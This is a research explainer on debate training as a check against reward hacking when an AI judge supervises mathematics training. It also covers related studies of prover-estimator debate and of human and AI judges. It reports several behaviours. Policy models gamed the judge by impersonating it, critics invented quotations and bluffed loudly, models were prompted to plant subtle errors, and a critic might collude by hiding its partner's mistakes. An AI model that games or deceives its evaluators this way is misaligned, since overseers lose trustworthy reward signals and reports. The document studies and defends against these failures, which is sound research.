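Without a critic, the policy's reward rose throughout training while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of falling.

MCC can also change with the share of right answers, but that effect is too small to explain the decline. A judge that always approved 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would score 0.69 if 73% of the answers were right, and 0.71 if 60% were.

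The peaks on the validation problems were fairly close together:

| Method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The critic recovered a little under half of what the policy lost by training on a judge instead of an answer key:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%.$$

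This 45% is quite uncertain. A rough calculation from the reported intervals gives a range of about 17% to 74%. The researchers put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, although they tend to fail together when the problem is hard. If the effective sample size were only a quarter of the nominal size, the probability would be about 93%. So the critic probably raised the peak by a couple of points.

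The plateau matters more to a developer. On a task with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy peaks, so a run without a critic will probably continue until accuracy has started to fall. With a critic, stopping late reduced accuracy only slightly in these runs. The fair comparison for such a task is therefore between accuracy on the plateau with a critic and accuracy when the developer happens to stop the run without one. The difference grows with the length of the run.

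However, part of the plateau may come from slower training. In the runs with a critic, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter because training two roles at once was otherwise unstable, and only half of each batch went towards solving problems. At any given step, the policy had therefore been optimized much less against the judge than a policy trained alone, which would make the judge seem to hold up for longer even if the critic had no effect.

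Slower training alone doesn't easily explain why the peak was higher, or why adding a rebuttal to the critique helped further with a weaker judge. However, the rebuttal also reduced the share of training spent on first answers from a half to a third. A cleaner test would be to train the policy without a critic at the lower learning rate, or to plot all the curves against KL divergence from the starting model, as Gao and colleagues did.

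Debate also takes more training steps to reach the peak, requires generating extra turns at each step, and complicates the software. Giving each role its own weights, so that neither interferes with the other's learning, would double the memory needed.

### How the policy gamed the judge

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The prompt mentioned a judge and an opponent called Bob, which probably suggested both characters. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

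One late answer addressed a problem about a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. It then counted $2^7=128$ orders, because any subset of the seven earlier letters might remain.

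But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some of the others before it arrives. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of $k+1$ positions or be absent, so the correct number is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

After giving its solution, the policy wrote several reviews of its own work, in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge finds the logic clean. It called the problem an "easy win" and repeated that it had to be rewarded. The real judge restated the solution step by step, accepted the assumption about letter 9 and approved the answer. Its summary had the secretary typing letter 9 last, but the policy's solution had it first, and the judge didn't mention the difference.

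Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the shift came from the policy, which had learned to write answers that led the judge to check less.

### What a critique gave the judge

In the runs with a critic, the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same tricks. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

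A debate from 65% of the way through training shows how a critique can help a judge that can't solve the problem. The task reduces to finding the smallest possible value of $EF$, where $E=a+b+c$ and $F=1/a+1/b+1/c$ add up to 8, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive numbers whose product is 1. Since $EF=E(8-E)$, the policy looked for the smallest possible $E$. It used a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a value of $E$ to be possible, and got about 3.62. This gave an answer of about 15.86, but the correct answer is about 15.97.

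The critic objected that no three positive numbers give the policy's value of $E$. The judge confirmed this, because reaching that value would require $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be equal, which would make $E$ exactly 3. The judge then tried several times to find the true minimum and failed, but it rejected the answer because of the flaw it had confirmed.

The judge was right in this case, but its rule makes such decisions harder than they look. It had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument sometimes leads to the right number. Even after confirming a flaw, a judge would strictly have to solve the problem itself to be sure the answer was wrong. The researchers think this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge only needs to locate one bad step. The accuracy curves also don't show whether debate improved the reasoning, because they track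 only final answers.

Debate might therefore do better than it did here on tasks such as proofs, where a bad step is itself a failure. It might do worse on tasks that depend on taste or values, because the judge has fewer facts to check a persuasive argument against. The researchers did not test either kind of task.

### A judge that can barely check

A judge that can't solve problems by itself should depend more on what the debaters tell it. To test this, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than fifty words.

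Without a critic, the policy gamed this judge very quickly, using remarks such as "The judge is convinced". MCC was more stable with a critic, and more stable still when a rebuttal was added. Accuracy followed the same order. With both, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge had been with only a critic.

In one of these debates, the policy correctly solved a pair of equations, $y=\frac{3}{4}x$ and $x^y=y^x$. The critic found no error and only urged the judge to check a derivative carefully. The policy replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge approved the answer in a few sentences. Without that reply, a judge this weak might have taken the vague warning to mean the answer was wrong.

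With both additions, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's had with a critic, but declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level for keeping accuracy high. This makes sense if the judge's errors are mostly noise at first. A judge that approves 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones still gives right answers 0.2 more reward on average, so the policy learns in the right direction, but slowly. If the policy then finds a trick that gets 80% of its wrong answers approved, training starts to favour wrong answers. Before a long run, a developer should therefore worry more about a good judge whose verdicts are getting worse than about a mediocre but steady one.

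The critic's tactics were poor in these runs, and the policy's rebuttals became louder and more accusatory. The researchers still see the result as tentative evidence in favour of extra turns, because the first answers improved even though the later turns weren't what they had hoped for.

### Players told to mislead

In another experiment, the researchers prompted the policy to give wrong answers. They advised it to solve each problem privately, plant one subtle error, and make sure the error changed the final result.

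Early in training, the policy did so, often clumsily. One problem asked for the smallest positive integer $n$ such that $n$ and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The policy showed that its method produced no solution in the cases it tried, then answered 1024. The seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and the judge rejected the answer. Sometimes the policy's output revealed that it was meant to be wrong, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

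Accuracy started much lower than usual, but training overrode the prompt and accuracy climbed to a similar peak, both with and without a critic. The researchers think this happened because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win approval than deceiving the judge. After the peak, the judge held up better with a critic than without one, as usual. When the weakened judge worked alone, gaming developed more slowly than under the normal prompt, perhaps because the policy spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions.

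With the weakened judge, the researchers also gave both players misleading prompts. The critic's prompt told it to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. Peak accuracy was again about the same, but the judge's verdicts were worse, and the critic was still inventing errors at the end of training. This is probably because the critic gained from every rejection, so training discouraged it from defending wrong answers but not from attacking right ones.

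Prompting a model to misbehave is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because the model has no other reason to do so. They left misbehaviour learned during training for future work. The team's shorter account, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try their hardest to win. It assumes that training begins with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported on models that had been made to underperform on chosen topics. They found that training corrected these models more slowly when the judge was weaker and, in a separate set-up, when debates were longer.

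### Whether the players were still learning

If the policy and the critic keep winning about as often as before, both may have stopped improving, or both may be improving at the same speed. The matches against slightly earlier and later opponents, which showed no clear cycling, also help distinguish these cases.

Later versions of the policy won more often against a given critic for about the first 40% of training, while later critics won more often against a given policy for about the first quarter. Neither trend was consistent after those points. This fits the accuracy curve, which also levelled off around 40% of the way through training, and suggests that the policy had largely stopped learning by then.

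The researchers don't know why learning stopped about 2.6 points short of the answer-key run. The critic may be part of the reason, since it seems to have stopped improving first, and a policy gets little training signal to fix errors that its critic doesn't find. In the side experiment with known answers, the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge, so more persuasive honest critics might close some of the gap.

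### Simpler ways to help the judge

Two other methods were meant to make the judge's task easier without a critic. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one. The chosen solution earned 1 and the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that an incorrect solution would be less likely to pass next to a correct one. Instead, the policy gamed this judge faster than one that read single solutions, even though both made the same number of judgments. The judge was choosing partly for reasons other than correctness.

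A comparison always has a winner, and this probably made the problem worse. If each solution has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the other, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. In those 58% of comparisons, correctness can't decide the result, so the reward goes to style or luck. Real attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the share even higher. (This was a preliminary test without separate validation problems.)

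In the second method, the policy had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that keeping to the format left the model with less capacity for mathematics. They also tried debates that could end in a draw, but these did no better than training without a critic.

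These results make the main comparison somewhat more convincing. Changing what the judge sees isn't enough to help, and two plausible changes did harm.

### Which curves to watch

The accuracy and MCC curves could be computed only because the problems had known answers. On an ordinary task, a developer would have only the other curves.

| Measurement | Needs known answers? | What happened in these runs |
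|---|---|---|
| Policy's reward | No | Rose with and without a critic, but less with one |
| Gap between training and validation reward | No | Stayed small even while the policy gamed the judge |
| Length of the judge's evaluations | No | Fell from 3,000 to 500 words without a critic |
| Answers that impersonate the judge | No | Reached about 90% without a critic |
| Win rates against earlier and later opponents | No | Showed progress until about 40% of training |
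| Policy's accuracy | Yes | Fell after its peak without a critic, levelled off with one |
| Judge's MCC | Yes | Fell steadily without a critic, stayed stable for much longer with one |

The second row is the most likely to mislead. Developers usually compare rewards on training problems and new problems, and take a small gap as a sign that the model hasn't merely memorised its training data. Here, the gap was much larger in the answer-key run than in the runs with a judge.

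When the researchers repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems, the difference grew. Gaming developed faster, and its reward still carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They argue that this happens because a weakness in the judge tends to be the same on every question, while a mathematical method helps only with some. They warn that even a few exploitable prompts could therefore teach a policy a trick that it uses everywhere.

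The length of the judge's evaluations is easy to record, but it doesn't reliably distinguish protocols that work from those that fail. With the weakened judge, it fell under every protocol, including the one that worked best. A sharp fall is still a good reason to read some transcripts. Searching for answers that mention the judge would have found the main trick early, but such a search only finds tricks someone has thought of, so it is better to read a sample of the highest-scoring recent answers too. Win rates against other checkpoints show when the players have stopped learning, but they also rise when a policy gets better at deceiving the judge.

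A developer without an answer key therefore still needs some reference judgments from late in the run, and the number depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. If accuracy is around 75% and the developer compares two checkpoints, about 150 checked answers from each are enough for a 10-point fall to exceed two standard errors, but a 2-point difference takes about 3,750 from each. Careful human review can detect a collapse at reasonable expense, but it would rarely confirm a gain as small as the critic's effect on peak accuracy.

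For tasks with no clear right answer, the Google DeepMind team suggests training with a smaller policy and judge and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as the reference. The more powerful model could still share some of the judge's blind spots.

Another option is to mix a few hundred problems with known answers into the training data and use the answers only for measurement. If the judge starts approving wrong solutions to those problems, it is probably approving bad work elsewhere too. This would reveal a trick that works on almost any question, such as impersonating the judge, but not one that works only on essays.

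## Recognising and limiting a critic that games the judge

Problems with known answers can also reveal when the judge makes the opposite error and starts rejecting correct solutions. In a debate, the critic earns reward for causing this error, and its task is easier than the policy's.

### The critic's advantage

The critic writes after reading the policy's answer, so it can fit its attack to that answer and to whatever it has learned about the judge. Suppose there are 20 possible false objections to a correct answer, and each independently has a 5% chance of fooling the judge. A critic that picks one at random succeeds 5% of the time. A critic that could predict which objections would work would succeed whenever at least one of them did. The probability of that is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

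The reward makes this worse, because it pays for any rejection. When training compares several critiques of one correct answer, it reinforces whichever misleads the judge most. These cases also become more common as the policy improves. Once 75% of answers are right, three quarters of the critic's practice is on answers that it ought to endorse. (Some correct answers do contain badly justified steps, so attacking one isn't always a bluff.)

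### Debate training without a word limit

In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes this to verbosity bias, the judge's tendency to trust longer arguments. In a shorter account, the team also reports that the policy's accuracy collapsed. They give no figures for these runs in either document. The researchers now think that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the players are restricted.

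The policy can still learn from a critic that usually wins, provided the judge approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge approves 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. With one vote per answer, the difference exceeds two standard errors after about 70 answers of each kind, so the policy can learn, although slowly. If the approval rates fall to 5% and 4%, it takes about 3,400 of each. At those rates, the policy learns mostly from noise and from any trick that survives the critique.

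### Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words

In the main runs, the team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits prevented the collapse, with similar training curves and peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the policy's accuracy stayed stable.

The critic still tried weak objections under these limits. It complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. Such complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. In one debate, the task was to find every $x$ for which $\log_2 x$, $1+\log_4 x$ and $\log_8 4x$ form a geometric sequence. The policy correctly answered 64 and 1/4. The critic claimed the policy had contradicted itself in the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through that case and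 found the terms would be 0, 1 and 2/3, which aren't a geometric sequence. It approved the answer.

The researchers warn that a word limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to see it, but they didn't measure how often this happened. The successful critique in the $EF$ problem had only about 70 words and gave no proof, so the judge had to confirm the flaw alone. A judge that couldn't do the algebra couldn't have told this critique from a false one. A tight limit therefore probably does harm mainly when an error takes several steps to demonstrate, and a weak judge is least likely to find such errors without help.

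### Signs of judge hacking

| Sign | How to measure it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The critic wins on nearly every question | Share of votes against the policy | Most answers may really be wrong, especially early on |
| Its turns get longer | Average words per critique | Harder errors take longer to explain, and a word limit hides the trend |
| It invents quotations | Search the policy's answer for each quoted passage | A change of notation can look like an invention |
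| Emphasis replaces argument | Count bold text, capitals and words such as "catastrophic" | A critic can shout about a real error |
| Concessions vanish | Share of critiques that endorse the answer | This also happened in the runs that worked |
| The policy's accuracy falls | Reference judgments on a sample | A policy that games the judge causes the same fall |

Several of these signs appeared together when the Google DeepMind team weakened the judge by removing its reasoning. The judge was easily swayed, and the critic regularly made up quotations from the policy's solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. It put these claims in bold and capitals. Its valid objections were almost always about copying mistakes.

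The critic's win rate is much more informative with a rough estimate of the policy's accuracy. If the judge rejects a share $w$ of all answers and a share $a$ of all answers is right, then at least $w+a-1$ of all answers must be both right and rejected. With $w=0.95$ and $a=0.70$, that is at least 65% of all answers, or about 93% of the right ones. A developer can estimate $a$ from a small sample of reference judgments. The most direct measurement is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Developers should check it separately from the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, because a critic that games the judge can reduce wrong approvals while causing the judge to reject many more right answers.

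### Does it matter if the critic bluffs?

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind keep only the policy's first answer and discard everything that follows. The critic resembles a defence attorney who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. They accept that it may lie, as long as the policy's first answer ends up correct and aligned. A harsh critic might even help, since the policy has to write a solution convincing enough to survive unfair attacks.

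The critic models demanded that the judge reject solutions because of supposedly catastrophic, irrefutable flaws, and the shorter account concedes that this "does not necessarily inspire confidence". If a critic can win votes by using capital letters, the judge isn't reliably judging whether solutions are correct, and the critic has less reason to learn to find real errors.

The correct reading depends on whether bluffs work equally well against right and wrong answers. If they lower approval of both by the same amount, they add noise and slow the policy's learning but don't push it towards wrong answers. If they work better against right answers, perhaps because a careful solution has more steps to dispute, they start to favour wrong ones. In the main runs the judge's verdicts stayed fairly accurate, which supports the tolerant reading for that judge and those limits.

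Tolerating a critic that games the judge carries a further risk when the same model writes both the answers and the critiques. The developer discards the critic's arguments but keeps the weights trained to produce them, so learning to bluff as a critic might make the model less honest in its ordinary answers. Nobody has shown that this happens, but tests of accuracy on mathematics problems couldn't detect it. Training the critic as a separate copy of the model would avoid the risk.

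### Rising accuracy with a failing judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its work with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a debating model on mathematics. Their policy's accuracy rose, but their critic learned to win with spurious critiques.

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
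| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | MATH, an easier set that the model had largely mastered |
| Private reasoning | Any length | At most 768 tokens |
| Critique length | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Policy's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |
| Judge | Stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic | Increasingly rejected right answers |

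With the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps of training with four-turn debates, mostly because the judge rejected more right answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, typically as incomplete or not a proper proof. It also learned to call a solution correct in its opening critique and then attack it in the final turn, when the policy could no longer respond. The stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

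Accuracy probably rose despite this because right answers still survived somewhat more often than wrong ones. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to work within the 768-token limit. The Google DeepMind researchers think Wells and colleagues adopted that limit because the model was otherwise too good at the task. Each configuration ran only once, so these results are best treated as an illustration.

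The critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main runs, so the order of speeches can't by itself explain the different outcomes. The word limit is a more likely cause. A critique of 768 tokens can hold more than 500 words of ordinary English, several times Google DeepMind's highest limit, and the Google DeepMind team saw judge hacking too when it set no limit. Intimidating critiques probably also swayed the Llama judge more easily. The easy problems may have contributed as well, since a critic that is rarely given a wrong answer has few chances to earn reward by finding real errors. The two experiments differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show how much each one matters. Repeating the Wells experiment with critiques limited to 100 words and everything else unchanged would help isolate the effect of the word limit.

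### The prover-estimator experiment

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the failed attempt, mentioned earlier, to train language models under the prover-estimator protocol. In that protocol, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims and the estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou used separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model, for the two roles. The claims were answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. A stronger model checked the final subclaim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

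Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator updated in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0. The prover updated every fifth iteration by reinforcement learning. Neither clearly improved:

- The estimator's accuracy moved around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score stayed noisy.
- The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes.
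- The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat.

Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters trained for longer, but their estimators' scores still fluctuated heavily and their provers' rewards stayed near zero. The larger one took four days to run 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator scored nearly everything close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

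Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives are structurally mismatched with what gradient-based training can learn, and that a lack of scale isn't the main reason for the failure. Their results support this only weakly. Their abstract describes agents converging on degenerate strategies, but the prover's KL divergence hardly changed, so it hadn't converged on anything. They say themselves that it behaves much like the untrained model. The prover in the main run was updated once every five iterations, for a total of at most 20 updates, which is very few for reinforcement learning on a hard task.

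The set-up also departed from the theory, because the estimator was trained to be calibrated instead of to beat the prover, and the debates were shallow. Guan and Hou list this shallowness among their limitations, along with model size and computing power, and acknowledge that they never tested obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The experiment does show that small models don't learn this game from a few dozen updates. Evidence of a structural mismatch would require a prover that learned a lot but learned the wrong thing. The critics that won with length and capital letters, although they were playing a different game, come closer to that.

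Guan and Hou propose next steps that would help separate the explanations. They would first check that the stronger model's verdicts are consistent, then measure whether the subclaims make sense, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and only then train both players together. If a competent prover and a calibrated estimator still ended up in degenerate play, the evidence for the structural claim would be much stronger.

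In the prover-estimator game, the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the prover does, possibly in a complicated way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer protocol in which honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. The protocol might remove one source of difficulty, since a strategy that doesn't depend on the opponent should be easier to learn, but it wouldn't help a model that can't write coherent subclaims.

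### Word limits and rebuttals as remedies

Word limits are the best-supported remedy, because they turned a failing training run into a working one. But the right limit depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges, including a Llama model, favoured longer responses even when the extra text added nothing, while a Claude judge preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A developer can test a judge for length bias before training by padding some critiques of correct answers with empty text and checking whether the judge rejects more of those answers. If it doesn't, a tight limit may suppress useful explanations for little benefit.

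A rebuttal helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge but made no difference to the standard one. Who speaks after the rebuttal also matters, because in the Wells experiment a fourth turn allowed the critic to change its position once the policy had finished. Barring new claims from the last turn would prevent this, and so would having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, since neither could then adapt to the other.

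### Objections the judge can check

Invented quotations are the easiest form of bluff to prevent. In the experiments that *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes, the judge can't read the story under discussion, but the debaters can support their arguments with certified quotes from it. Quotes in critiques of a written solution could be checked too, since a program can search the solution for each quoted passage and reject any critique that contains an invented one. This search doesn't show whether the quoted step is wrong. To show that, the critic has to supply something like an input on which the submitted code fails, as in the validator-based training described earlier.

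Human judges may benefit from checkable evidence too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge written debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Of those who explained their decision, the ones who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, and careful readers may be more likely both to focus on physical evidence and to judge correctly. But it suggests asking judges to name the piece of evidence that decided the case.

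### Penalties for refuted objections

A penalty can make bluffing unprofitable even when reviewers check few critiques. Take the earlier example of a critic that averages 0.05 by conceding a correct answer and 0.20 by inventing a flaw. If reviewers check 5% of critiques and recognise every bluff they check, a penalty of $k$ costs the bluffer $0.05k$ on average. Bluffing stops paying when

$$0.20-0.05k<0.05,$$

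which means a penalty above 3. If reviewers recognise only half of the bluffs, the penalty has to exceed 6.

Honest objections would sometimes incur the penalty too. If reviewers wrongly refute a fifth of the real objections they check, an honest critic facing a penalty of 3 loses an average of 0.03 per objection. This small loss is enough to discourage objections that rarely persuade the judge, which may include subtle ones.

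Neither Google DeepMind nor Wells and colleagues trained with such a penalty, so the evidence comes from work on critiques outside debate. Xi and colleagues found that critics became either too timid or too aggressive when their reward depended on how another model revised its answer. *ReCrit* (2026) scores the change in an answer after a critique stage. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one, 0.6 for keeping a right one, and −0.1 for leaving a wrong one uncorrected. The last penalty is small so that the model doesn't learn to revise answers blindly. These scores require known answers, but a developer could use them on training data that has an answer key. A critic might then learn to behave well only on similar problems, so the developer would still need to review some of its critiques on other problems.

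### Stronger judges, people and juries

A stronger judge slowed the judge hacking in the Wells experiment, and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the judge was above some threshold of ability. But relying on a stronger judge partly defeats the purpose, since debate is meant to help when the judge is weaker than the models it supervises. General ability also poorly predicts how well a judge handles arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known science and technology. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance.

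People gained more from these debates, going from 41.3% to 57.6%, but rhetoric can still sway them. In some of the debates that Liu and colleagues used, one side padded its argument, used jargon, relied on logical fallacies or anchored the reader to an early claim. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong, by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Padding had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

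Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the size of the shift should be treated with caution. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulating side, and they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weak evidence about the effect of giving the critic the last word, because there were only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two.

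Another option is to use several judges that make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel of AI judges improved significantly, even with more members. Judges that share a weakness for confident language will all be misled by the same critique, so a developer should test whether their errors overlap before adding more judges.

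### When the players stop competing

All these remedies are meant for a critic that tries too hard to win. Debate also fails if the critic isn't trying. The judge approves an answer partly because the critic looked for flaws and found none that held up. If the critic didn't really look, the lack of valid objections is only weak evidence that the answer is good.

Suppose 30% of answers are wrong. If the critic exposes 90% of those and the judge also rejects 5% of the right ones, about 4% of approved answers are wrong. If the critic deliberately stays silent about real errors and the judge can't find them alone, that figure rises to about 31%. In both cases, the judge sees no serious objection to the answers it approves.

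The competitive reward normally discourages the critic from approving bad work. But the two players' rewards always add up to 1, so if they share weights, a model that cared about its total reward across both roles would gain nothing by winning in either. Ordinary training credits each turn separately and doesn't encourage such reasoning. A model that already had its own goals might reason this way anyway, and could then approve its own bad work when acting as the critic.

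Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest running full debates to catch bad behaviour during deployment only with models that have already been through debate training. A developer can also test whether the critic still reports the policy's errors by planting known errors in answers from both the policy and an unrelated model. If the critic reports the errors in the unrelated model's answers but not similar ones in the policy's, the critic and the policy have probably stopped competing.
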